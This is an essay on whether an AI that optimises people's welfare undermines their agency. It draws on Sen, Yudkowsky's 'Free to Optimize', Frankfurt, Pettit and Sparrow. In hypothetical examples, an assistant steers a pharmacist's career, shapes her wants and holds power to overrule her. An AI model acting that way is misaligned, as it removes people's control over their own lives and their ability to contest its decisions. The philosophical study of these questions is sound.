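# Whether optimising people's welfare on their behalf undermines their agency

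## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

The relation between welfare and agency is a topic in moral and political philosophy, economics and, more recently, AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Agency is a person's capacity to form aims and affect what happens by acting on them. Parents, doctors and governments have long had to decide how far to override a person's own decisions to promote that person's welfare. A common objection to overriding them is that people who try to help tend to misjudge what would be beneficial. A very capable AI might not make such mistakes, which raises the question of whether any objection would remain.

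A short post by the user elbow921 on the web forum LessWrong, *Why FAI will not be an expected utility maximizer*, states the worry plainly. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe and good for people.) The post describes a superintelligent system that scores every possible state of the world and then brings about the one that scores highest. Under such a system, elbow921 concludes, "No human has any say in what will happen." As an example of a dystopia, elbow921 gives a community whose members are happy but secretly manipulated, apparently a reference to B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. elbow921 adds that, on almost any scoring rule, the highest-scoring world would be very different from the present one, to which people are attached. That objection is about unfamiliarity rather than agency, since people could also have no say in a familiar world.

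The post allows one exception in a footnote. If the scoring rule refers to an emulated human brain, and that emulation shapes the world by choosing what the AI maximises, then a human does have a say. elbow921 does not expect this to happen in practice. But the exception matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because it makes people's say depend on what the score measures as well as on the fact that something is maximising it. What the score measures also matters for the post's claim that people value autonomy. If they do, a score that ignores autonomy is a bad score, but showing that no score could include it takes a further argument.

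### Utility functions and optimisers

The technical name for such a scoring rule is a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An optimiser is an agent that selects actions to make the number as high as possible. Since actions rarely have certain results, the optimiser multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

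EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose an AI assistant manages the career of a hospital pharmacist, Ruth. A cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a post with a utility of 80 and a 10 per cent chance of one with a utility of 30, so its expected utility is 75. A bolder plan has even chances of utilities of 100 and 40, so its expected utility is 70. The assistant chooses the cautious plan.

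The numbers can come from a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that a preference ordering ranks options by comparing them two at a time. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are a matter of convention, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem doesn't limit what people may care about or specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are end states, "Ruth runs the pharmacy" has the same value however it came about, whereas if they are whole histories, the value can be higher because Ruth chose the job.

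Economists have used "utility" to mean a state of mind, such as satisfaction, and also to mean a ranking of things by what a person prefers. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1985) shows in *The Standard of Living* that the two meanings can rank the same situations in opposite ways. Suppose someone prefers basket B to basket A in both of two years but enjoys everything less in the second. In the first year, A would give her 8 units of satisfaction and B would give her 10. In the second, A would give her 4 and B would give her 6. If she has A in the first year and B in the second, her purchases have improved by her own tastes, but her satisfaction has dropped from 8 to 6. An optimiser instructed to raise her utility would need to know which meaning to use.

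A person who maximises her own utility loses no agency by doing so. If Ruth's preferences are consistent, saying that she maximises a utility function only means that she keeps choosing what she prefers. The worry arises when someone else, such as an assistant, maximises Ruth's utility for her. The worry remains even if the assistant has an exact copy of her utility function, because the assistant is still the one acting on her preferences.

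### What welfare is, and whether agency is part of it

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The families differ a good deal in how they treat agency.

For hedonists, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Running one's own life then adds to welfare only so far as it feels good, so an optimiser that gave people this feeling while running their lives for them would not reduce their welfare. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the standard objection. For the rest of her life, the machine would give a person whatever experiences she thought most valuable, without her knowing that she was on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a great mistake, because people want to do things as well as to have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that such intuitions themselves help people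 get pleasure, since people enjoy activities more when they value them for their own sake. Sen raises the different case of a poor, exploited, overworked and ill person whom religion or propaganda has made content. Sen finds it incredible that this person is doing well merely because he is satisfied.

On desire theories, a person's welfare consists in getting what they want. On the usual version it does not matter who brings this about, so agency counts towards welfare only to the extent that people want to do things themselves. If Ruth wants there to be a good textbook on her subject, an AI can fulfil her desire by writing one, but not if she wants to write one herself. Theories that simply add up fulfilled desires also seem to imply that addiction can make someone better off. Derek Parfit's example is a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The supply is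 free and endless, so the addict can always fulfil this desire. Some desire theorists answer by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict.

The remaining family is objective list theories, on which some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person independently of pleasure or desire. Only on these theories can agency be part of welfare in its own right. Some philosophers, including James Griffin and Connie Rosati, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would put autonomy on the list. An optimiser using a list that includes autonomy has a reason to leave Ruth some decisions, though it may still take them away if she gains enough of the other items. None of these theories of welfare settles what others may do to her, since someone could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still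 believe that nobody may impose it.

### Agency and its neighbours

Psychologists study the sense of agency, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (James Moore, 2016) defines as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) gives the example of flipping a switch and feeling that one has lit the room. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026), people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central causal role. Help from a machine can even strengthen the feeling. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) reviews experiments in which people controlled a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. They reported a greater sense of agency when robotic assistance improved their performance,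 even when they knew about the assistance. The effect may disappear for people who already have good control without help. So a survey in which users of an AI assistant report feeling in charge of their lives would be weak evidence that they are.

Autonomy, or self-government, is more demanding than agency. A person is autonomous when she lives by aims that she has thought about and holds as her own. Someone under hypnosis might pursue an aim effectively, and so have a sort of agency, but have little autonomy.

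According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because the paternalist believes it will promote her welfare, interests or values. "Without consent" is broader than "against consent", so it includes people who don't know that anything is being done to them. The interference condition is harder to apply. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has infringed. The worry about agency covers more than paternalism, because much of what a powerful optimiser would do resembles this bequest. It would control which offers people receive, and need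 not stop them from doing anything.

### Sen's distinction between well-being and agency

An optimiser of welfare cannot always avoid these problems by finding out what people aim at and helping them get it, because people do not always aim at their own welfare. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. His example in *The Standard of Living* is someone who fights successfully for a cause but sacrifices a great deal for it, perhaps even their life. This person has a large "agency achievement", Sen's term for success in whatever one has set out to do, without a matching gain in well-being.

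Ruth turns down a promotion and spends four years of evenings, and most of her savings, campaigning to keep a rural hospital open. She ends up tired and poorer, as she knew she would. Her choice isn't irrational, because she cares more about the hospital than about her comfort. Sen would call this "commitment", which means acting when the act brings no net benefit to oneself. If she had campaigned because other people's distress made her miserable, and felt better for helping, he would call it "sympathy", which is part of her own well-being.

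A desire theorist may reply that the campaign fulfilled Ruth's strongest desire and so made her better off. But that reply makes self-sacrifice almost impossible, because anyone who knowingly gives up everything for a cause and succeeds would count as better off. Sen's distinction fits better with how people speak of sacrifice.

The distinction affects what an assistant would do. If it maximises Ruth's welfare, it will try to keep her out of the campaign. An assistant that maximises the success of her aims might itself save the hospital with a few well-placed messages to the ministry, leaving her nothing to do. Her aim would then be met, but she would have made no difference. So Sen's agency achievement is not quite the same as agency in the sense of making a difference by acting.

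### Four things "undermine" can mean

The claim that an optimiser undermines Ruth's agency can mean that her choices stop affecting results, that she loses options or abilities, that someone else has the final say, or that her wants come from outside her. An argument that establishes one of these may not establish the others, so the later sections test each one separately. In every version of the example below, the assistant means well and Ruth's career goes very well.

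A person's choices may have no effect on what happens to her. The assistant has worked out that Ruth will do best as head pharmacist of a teaching hospital, and it steers events towards that outcome. If she applies, she gets the post. If she does not apply, an invitation arrives, and if she declines it, a merger puts her in the job anyway. Ruth applies and gets what she chose, but she would have got it whatever she chose. Philip Pettit (2001) argues in *Capability and Freedom* that a free person gets what she prefers because she prefers it, and would have got the alternative had she preferred that. Ruth could meet this condition without filling in every form herself. Pettit, following Sen, accepts that doctors respect an unconscious patient's liberty when they withhold a treatment the patient would have refused, even though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient's preference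 decides the treatment, although the patient makes no choice at the time. Similarly, if the assistant would have steered Ruth towards teaching had she preferred it, her preferences would still determine her career, even if her actions did little to bring it about.

An assistant can also take away options while leaving the choice to Ruth. Suppose it screens out every vacancy except the three it rates best, then lets her pick. Her pick makes a real difference, but she can no longer choose the job at the village school. In standard economic theory, this leaves her no worse off as long as the option she would have chosen remains. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that on this view a consumer left with only the best option, and so no choice, is exactly as well off as before. He separates how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to her well-being, so even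 someone who thinks Ruth is no worse off must admit that she is less free. A person may also be unable to use the options she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has every legal right to vote but no means of getting to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away. Similarly, after ten years in which the assistant has written her applications and judged her offers, Ruth may be free to apply for any job but unable to write a good application or judge an offer herself.

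Now suppose the assistant hides nothing and carries out every instruction, but could overrule Ruth without anyone being able to stop it. It has never used this power. Her choices take effect and all her options are open, but only as long as the assistant allows it. Pettit calls a preference satisfied on these terms "favour-dependent" and denies that this amounts to freedom. In the tradition he defends, Ruth's position is called domination. A familiar idea in law is that the way a decision is made can matter apart from the decision itself. Sen observes in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that sentencing someone without a proper trial can violate a right whatever verdict a fair trial would have reached.

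Finally, suppose that Ruth can dismiss the assistant tomorrow, that every post is open to her and that her choice settles the matter. But over two years the assistant has selected what she reads, whom she meets and which of her successes earn praise, and she has come to want a career in management. Pettit considers a prisoner who will stay in jail whatever he prefers. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, the prisoner could free himself by learning to like the cell, and by the same reasoning a warder could free him by teaching him to like it. The charge that the assistant undermined Ruth's agency by shaping her wants faces a difficulty, because all wants have outside causes. Ruth may have taken up pharmacy because a schoolteacher encouraged her, and few would say that the teacher undermined her agency. Some influence is also unavoidable, since an assistant that shows Ruth a list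 of vacancies has to put one of them at the top. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that influence is unavoidable in their defence of "nudges", which are changes in how choices appear that leave every option in place.

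## The case that a guaranteed good outcome leaves a person's choices without effect

In one version of Ruth's story, she became head pharmacist whether she applied, held back or refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) discusses cases like this. Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, describes optimisation as squeezing the future into regions that rank high in one's preferences. On his account, people live by their own strength when they do this for themselves, imperfectly but with some understanding of how their actions lead to results. Another agent helps them when it squeezes their future in roughly the direction they are already squeezing it.

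Human helpers usually leave a good deal undone. They can't exploit every connection between action and result that the person understands, so the person can still affect the outcome. A far more capable helper might leave nothing for the person's choices to change. People have almost no experience of being cared for by someone much cleverer than they are. Parents are the closest comparison, and even they can't predict a child's life in detail.

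Yudkowsky thinks that strong help can harm people by cutting the links between their choices and good results, and by weakening their will to try if they believe that help will always arrive. His evidence for the loss of motivation is that some children with enormous trust funds never become strong, though others with the same advantages do. A helper might try to keep people motivated by lying about how reliable the help is. Yudkowsky objects that people can want to steer their lives, not merely to believe that they do. The lie also would not restore the links between their choices and the results.

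### The million dollars

In Yudkowsky's main example, with Ruth as the person helped, an AI models her mind and surroundings well enough to predict that she will make $999,750 if it leaves her alone. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She then makes $999,750, as she would have anyway. Yudkowsky asks how far she has lived by her own strength, and has two speakers answer.

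One speaker focuses on the size of the AI's gift, which was 0.025 per cent of Ruth's money; she made the other 99.975 per cent herself. The second speaker objects to the policy behind the gift. If Ruth had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given her the whole $1,000,000. She would have had a million whatever she did, so the speaker argues that her attempt to steer her own future was an illusion. The first speaker asks sarcastically whether an AI that simply gave her $1,000,000 and let her earn another $999,750 would have interfered less, and the second, after a moment's thought, says that it would.

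The table shows why. It gives Ruth's total for three levels of earnings.

| Ruth earns | Fixed gift of $250 | Top-up to exactly $1,000,000 | Flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Under either fixed gift, large or small, Ruth keeps each extra dollar she earns. Under the top-up, the AI gives her a dollar less for each dollar she earns, so her total never changes. The top-up removes counterfactual dependence. A result depends on a choice in this sense if a different choice would have brought a different result. The large fixed gift is 4,000 times the size of the $250 gift, but it preserves this dependence. As the policy speaker puts it, "The second AI helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less."

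Dependence comes in degrees. If e is what Ruth earns and g(e) is what the AI gives to someone who earns e, her total is

T(e) = e + g(e)

How much Ruth's earnings affect what she ends up with depends on how g changes with e. An AI that made up only 40 per cent of any shortfall from a million would leave her with $400,000, $700,000 or $999,850 in the three cases, so an extra dollar of earnings would be worth 60 cents to her. Yudkowsky's AI acts to ensure that Ruth has *at least* a million, so if she were going to earn $1,200,000 it would neither give nor take anything. A guaranteed minimum therefore removes the effect of her earnings only when they fall below that minimum. An optimiser that looks for the best result available has no such stopping point, so it threatens people's influence more than a safety net does.

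### Whether to hold the gift or the policy fixed

The two speakers could agree on every figure in the table, but they disagree about which column applies to Ruth. The gift speaker thinks the AI has paid its $250 and will pay nothing more, so if Ruth stopped working now she would have $250. The policy speaker thinks the top-up column applies. Both columns show $1,000,000 for the amount she actually earned, so no record of what happened could settle the disagreement.

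Yudkowsky's speaker defends the policy reading by appealing to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. People who take only the closed box reason that if they were going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. By the same reasoning, if Ruth were going to be idle, the AI would have foreseen that and paid her the million. People who take both boxes think the contents are already settled, and they will side with the gift speaker.

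The argument depends on a disputed answer to Newcomb's problem only because Yudkowsky's AI pays in advance. Suppose instead that the AI waits until Ruth has finished working and then makes up the difference. Her choices then affect the payment in the ordinary way, so even someone who would take both boxes must agree that working harder would not have changed her total. The assistant in Ruth's career story does this when it arranges an invitation after she fails to apply. An AI that makes corrections along the way is also more realistic, because it does not have to foresee a whole career.

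One commenter on *Free to Optimize* proposed measuring the AI's help by asking what Ruth would have made without it. The answer is $999,750, so the gift speaker is right on this test. It is a good test of how much the AI added, but it doesn't measure how much Ruth's own choices affected the total. The flat gift shows that the two don't always go together.

The gift speaker has a subtler complaint. An AI might give Ruth a million because it gives everyone a million, or because it has calculated that this will bring her to exactly $1,999,750. The policy speaker minds only the calculated gift, although the same money changes hands. Ruth's preferences would then seem to depend on the private reasoning of the AI, and the gift speaker asks how any AI could help someone so particular. The policy speaker replies that people sometimes care only about what works. Someone trying to cure cancer need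 not mind who finds the cure, or how. Running one's own life is different, and an AI that serves people has to respect their wish not to have it optimise them too hard. (Whether a utility function can depend on how the optimiser decides is a matter for the section on utility functions that include agency.)

A commenter offered a correction that makes most of this unnecessary. Ruth should care about how the AI would have acted had she worked more or less hard, and about its reasoning only as a guide to that. If she had been going to earn $500,000, the AI that aims at exactly $1,999,750 would have given her $1,499,750, while the AI with a flat policy would still have given her $1,000,000. An outsider could in principle detect this difference by watching how the AIs treat people with different earnings. Another commenter added that differences in results should be proportional to differences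 in what people do. The correction seems right, and it turns an obscure demand about an AI's thoughts into a demand about its behaviour.

A harder objection is that a great deal still depends on Ruth even under the top-up. She ends up with a million dollars either way, but her decision whether to work determines whether she also has a career or years of leisure. The commenter who made this point found it odd that someone who cared little how she became wealthy should care so much how the AI decided on its gift. The objection shows that anyone who claims "her choices have no effect" needs to specify which effects they mean. If the AI fixes only her wealth, she still decides nearly everything else about her life. She decides less if it also compensates for her choices of work, friends and home, and she has nothing left to decide only if it fixes her whole history. So the argument is weak against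 an optimiser with a narrow target and gets stronger as the target widens, and welfare is a very wide target.

### Being predictable and being compensated for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines determinism as the thesis that the facts of the past, together with the laws of nature, entail every truth about the future. If it is true, the distant past already entailed Ruth's income, so one might think the AI has taken nothing from her. Yudkowsky answers that Ruth is part of physics. Physics has to determine her future for her to determine it, because her deliberation is one of the physical processes that produce the result. The past does not bypass her deliberation and settle her income before she can act, but an AI that surveys the possible results and picks one beforehand does something like that.

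If the AI only made forecasts, Ruth's choices would still affect how much money she had. Suppose it writes "$999,750" on a card, seals the card in an envelope and gives her nothing. The forecast is right, but if she had been going to earn $500,000, the card would have read "$500,000", and she would have had that amount instead. With the top-up, the AI uses the same forecast to cancel the effect of her choices on how much she ends up with.

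The philosopher Paul Torek gives a general form of this reply in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*. He argues that an obstacle limits someone's control only if it would be there whatever the person did. He discusses Alfred Mele's story of Diana, a goddess who designs a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. In Torek's version, the act is stealing a wallet. An ordinary thief might miss the chance because his sister calls with exciting news, but Diana would foresee the call and make sure Ernie had turned off his phone. Psychologists use the term equifinality for cases like this, where the same result follows from many different starting conditions because an agent is aiming at it. Ordinary causes don't work this way, even in a deterministic world, since nothing in the weather or the distant past would adjust to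 ensure that Ernie stole the wallet.

Torek also defends the bolder claim that even the past is not wholly independent of Ruth. On our best theories, the basic laws of physics run both ways in time, so if she had acted differently, the microscopic details of the past would have been different too. The case against the top-up requires only the difference between a cause that leads to one result and an agent that would have found another way to the same result.

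Determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone could make the forecasts. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that will take 500 seconds to fall and then switch on a "Happy New Year" sign. As the first domino falls, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation reaches the earth in time to disable the switch. Whoever set up the dominoes could not have known this would happen, because no information travels faster than light. Over thirty years, events up to thirty light years away could interfere in the same way. Deery and Nahmias conclude that in a universe with laws like ours, no predictor could be certain of a person's distant future. If they are right, an AI that pays once and leaves cannot guarantee a result for long. It would have to stay and correct what goes wrong, which is the arrangement that most clearly leaves Ruth's choices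 without effect.

Most people seem to make a similar distinction. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter (2014) report evidence that most people do not see perfect prediction from brain activity as a threat to free will, unless it also makes them worry that someone is manipulating the person. Their experiments concern free will in general, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would feel about an AI that tops up their incomes.

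The AI controls whether Ruth gets her million more reliably than she does, but that does not by itself show that the million isn't her doing. Earlier work by Deery and Nahmias suggests otherwise. It holds that an agent is fully free only if no other cause of the action has a stronger and more stable connection to it than the agent does. Hannah Tierney and David Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, object that this account relies on two kinds of stable connection, which can conflict, and that any way of settling the conflict either gives odd verdicts about responsibility or undermines the account's reply to cases like Diana's. Responsibility also doesn't seem to be a fixed quantity for which agents compete, since two people who carry out a plan together can each be responsible for it.

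### A backup that never acts

The policy speaker said that Ruth's attempt to steer her future was an illusion. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) suggests that this goes too far. It attacks the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to choose anything else, he will use a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain to make him decide and act as Black wishes. Jones decides on that action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, or to withhold any praise he deserves, because everything happened as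 it would have without Black. On his view, being unable to do otherwise excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted as they did. He adds that a machine could play Black's part.

An AI with a policy of making up any shortfall could play a similar part. Suppose Ruth earns the full $1,000,000, so the AI pays nothing. She has done all the work herself, for her own reasons, yet her total doesn't depend on it, because she would have had $1,000,000 anyway. It would be strange to tell her that the AI had earned the money, or that her work was an illusion.

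In *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer (1982) writes, "An act can be yours without its being up to you." Fischer thinks that responsibility depends on the sequence of events that actually led to the act. A neurologist who manipulates someone's brain turns that person into a puppet, but one who would have done so and never needed to does not, even though the person could not have done otherwise in either case.

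Money is an outcome rather than an action, and Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1992) extend the idea to outcomes in *The Inevitable*. In one case, Sam shoots a mayor, as he planned. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain and would have used it to make him shoot if he had wavered. In another case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and Joan, who cannot stop it, deflects it towards a less crowded part of the city. Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, yet Sam seems responsible for the mayor's death, while Joan does not seem responsible for the fact that a missile hit Washington. To explain this, Fischer and Ravizza ask what would have happened if the person had acted differently and any backup that was not actually used had remained unused. If Sam had not fired and the device had stayed off, the mayor would have lived. The missile would have hit the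 city whatever Joan did, because it was already on its way.

Their test resembles the gift speaker's way of counting, and it reverses Yudkowsky's ranking of the two AIs on the question of who made Ruth a millionaire. In Yudkowsky's original case, if Ruth had not worked and the AI had paid nothing beyond its $250, she would have had only $250, so by this test she is responsible for becoming a millionaire. Under the flat gift, the AI has already paid out a million, like a missile in flight, and she would have been a millionaire however little she did. She is therefore responsible for the money beyond the first million but not for being a millionaire.

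Philip Swenson (2019) denies that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. In *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided*, he describes John, who is too lazy to try to save a drowning child. Unknown to John, sharks would have killed him before he reached the child. John seems not to be responsible for the death, and the obvious explanation is that he could not have prevented it. Swenson deals with Frankfurt's case by separating how much praise or blame people deserve from what they deserve it for. Black's presence does not reduce how much blame Jones deserves, but it does reduce what he is responsible for. Jones is responsible for acting on his own, which he could have avoided, but not for the fact that the action took place. Similarly, Ruth would deserve full credit for her work and would be responsible for having *earned* a million, but not for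 having a million.

Fischer had objected to an earlier reply of this type. He argued that Jones's remaining alternative is hardly control, since Jones could only trigger an intervention that would override his own reasoning. The objection has less force in Ruth's case, because she can deliberately stop work and spend ten years in the garden. The top-up AI fixes what she ends up with but leaves her to choose what she does, whereas Black would take over Jones's choice.

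So both sides can agree that Ruth's work is her own, but they still dispute whether the million is also her own in the sense that matters for praise. Praise is for what people have already done, and agency also matters to someone who is deciding what to do next. If Ruth knows about the top-up, the prospect of money gives her no reason to work. She might still carry on because she enjoys pharmacy, just as Frankfurt describes a man who knows that he faces an irresistible threat but acts on a decision he had already made. On Frankfurt's argument, then, she is the author of what she does but has no influence over how much she has. An account of agency needs to include authorship as well as counterfactual dependence, whose absence explains why she might give up.

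Swenson thinks a standing guarantee would also limit what people can do for one another. He compares two cases in which Justin throws a raft to his friend Taylor, who seems to be drowning. If Taylor was in no danger, Justin is responsible only for trying to help. But if Taylor would otherwise have drowned, Justin is responsible for the fact that his friend is alive, which Swenson thinks adds value to their friendship. With an AI lifeguard that never failed, Justin might still reach Taylor first and would deserve as much praise, but Taylor would have survived without him. If nobody could come to serious harm, nobody could make that difference to a friend. This would be a real loss, though few people at risk of drowning would refuse the lifeguard.

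### Stable rules in place of personal help

Yudkowsky's remedy starts from the legal doctrine that courts should follow precedent. He once thought the doctrine backward, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He changed his mind when he learned its usual rationale, that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict how the law will treat them. On this view, a legal system exists to give people a predictable environment in which to pursue their own goals, rather than to bring about the best result in each case.

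Yudkowsky applies the same thought to a very powerful AI. People would pray to anything that resembled a god, but nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane. They know that gravity does not adapt to individuals, so they learn how it works and use it. An AI might therefore give people a world with improved rules, stable and understandable enough for them to shape their own futures together, and otherwise leave them alone. In an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined such an AI fading into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanishing when nobody needed it any longer. He offers the proposal tentatively, as a minimum that any better solution ought to match.

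Two commenters found parallels in social policy. One preferred fixed unemployment benefits, a set amount each week for a set number of weeks, to an official deciding what would be good for each claimant. The other mentioned an unconditional income for everyone, which is the flat gift on a smaller scale. But rules can be stable and clear without protecting people's influence. If the state paid each citizen the difference between their earnings and $1,000,000, the rule would be stable and clear, but people's earnings would make no difference to what they had. The rules must also let results vary with what people do, which Yudkowsky seems to assume when he asks for rules that people can use to shape their futures.

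The main objection is that rules good enough to be worth having may need intelligence to run them. Unlike gravity, the things people would ask to improve, such as accidents and injustice, have no simple physical description. To enforce a rule that nobody dies by accident, something would have to tell a fall from a dive, and a climber who has misjudged a ledge from one who has knowingly accepted the risk. The commenter who raised the objection feared that an alien mind would end up controlling people's world, and suggested that people might understand that mind better if it at least resembled a person.

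Yudkowsky replied that what matters is simplicity for humans. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, yet people find judges easier to predict because they can reason similarly themselves. He conceded that a world with meddlers cleverer than humans would be less predictable even in this sense. When the commenter persisted, he answered that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. This answer works for an AI that designs rules and then leaves, but less well for one that has to apply them, since each decision about what counts as an accident is a judgement about a particular person, and people will soon start to plead their cases. Existing law already has some of this problem. Yudkowsky complains that no single mind can know all the regulations, and suggests a constitutional limit under which one person could read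 the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

If an AI that only designs the rules can foresee how each person will fare under each set of rules, then choosing the rules means choosing the results, and one commenter doubted that people in such a world would be steering at all. Under the earlier distinction, this depends on how the AI chooses. If it picks rules that suit people in general, Ruth will do better or worse depending on what she does, and the AI's foreknowledge doesn't make her choices less effective. If it picks them so that Ruth in particular ends up with a million, and would have picked others had she been lazier, it is topping her up indirectly. A single set of rules simple enough for millions of people to understand could hardly be tailored to each person's life, which is another reason to keep the rules simple.

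## The case that benevolent power over people is still a loss of freedom

An AI that gave people stable rules and then left them alone would let their choices have their full effect, but it could presumably also take the rules away. Ruth was in a similar position in an earlier version of her story, where the assistant carried out all her instructions but could have overruled her at any time. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, hold that she is unfree even if the assistant never overrules her.

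### The kindly master

Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this view today. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he explains that for the Romans a free person was someone without a boss. They illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master lets him.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines the terms more exactly. An agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but decides not to. The worker says what she thinks, but only with the employer's permission,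 even if she doesn't know it. If she learns of the employer's power years later, she discovers that she was less free than she had believed.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) uses Isaiah Berlin's image of doors to compare this account with two rivals. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free if nothing blocks the option the person wants, so only the door she pushes has to open. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like his cell. His own account, freedom as non-interference, requires every door to be open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will. Ruth is free by Berlin's test because every post is open to her, but she is not free by Pettit's because an assistant could close any of them.

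Pettit doesn't think every such power is serious. He is mainly concerned with power over "basic liberties", such as speaking one's mind, moving house and changing jobs. People have enough protection in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. Domination also comes in degrees, depending partly on how easily and safely the other agent could interfere.

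On Pettit's account, Ruth's assistant could dominate her even though it is not a person. He allows any agent to dominate, including a company or a state, and he counts as an agent any system that reliably achieves a goal across varying circumstances, guided by how it represents them. An optimiser fits this description almost by definition. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms Pettit answers, thinks the real complaint is about ranking below another human being. On that view an AI could not be Ruth's superior, though the people who ran it might be.

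Pettit and Kolodny also differ over goodwill. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald had only goodwill towards her and regretted having this power, Kolodny's complaint would lapse, but Nora could still live as she liked only because he let her. Pettit grants that Kolodny could still campaign for a better marriage law. But Pettit can more easily explain why wives with good husbands also needed one.

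### When power does not dominate

All laws interfere with someone, so if every power to interfere were domination, nobody living under a state could be free. Pettit avoids this result by exempting power that people control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes two conditions from Pettit's earlier work. Something must force the powerful to track people's interests as those people judge them, and people must be able to contest a decision effectively when they think it doesn't track those interests. A master who always consults his slave's wishes does not meet the first condition, because nothing forces him to consult them.

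In later work, Pettit describes dominating interference as interference that the person subjected to it does not control. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to hold any resignation letter she writes after midnight until morning, and can cancel the instruction whenever she likes. The assistant interferes with her, but she controls the interference. If the assistant adopted the same policy unasked and refused to drop it, it would dominate her, though the policy would do her just as much good.

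Citizens disagree about what a government should do, so they cannot each control it. Pettit therefore asks for shared control. A state would dominate its citizens if it could stop them leaving, single out individuals for special treatment, or impose whatever laws it liked. Constitutions can guarantee a right to leave, and the rule of law and independent courts can protect individuals from being singled out. Elections and the freedom to challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets limit its choice of laws. Pettit's test for the whole system is whether people who lose out, such as residents who learn that a prison will be built near their homes, have good reason to blame "tough luck" rather than ill will or indifference.

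### Sparrow's argument about superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks that research on friendly AI is an attempt to secure this luck, and that success would not be enough. A pet with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it. People living with a superintelligence would be in the same position, since only its own inclinations would stop it from interfering in their choices.

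Sparrow argues that even power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. One might object that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that the same could be true of a benevolent dictator.

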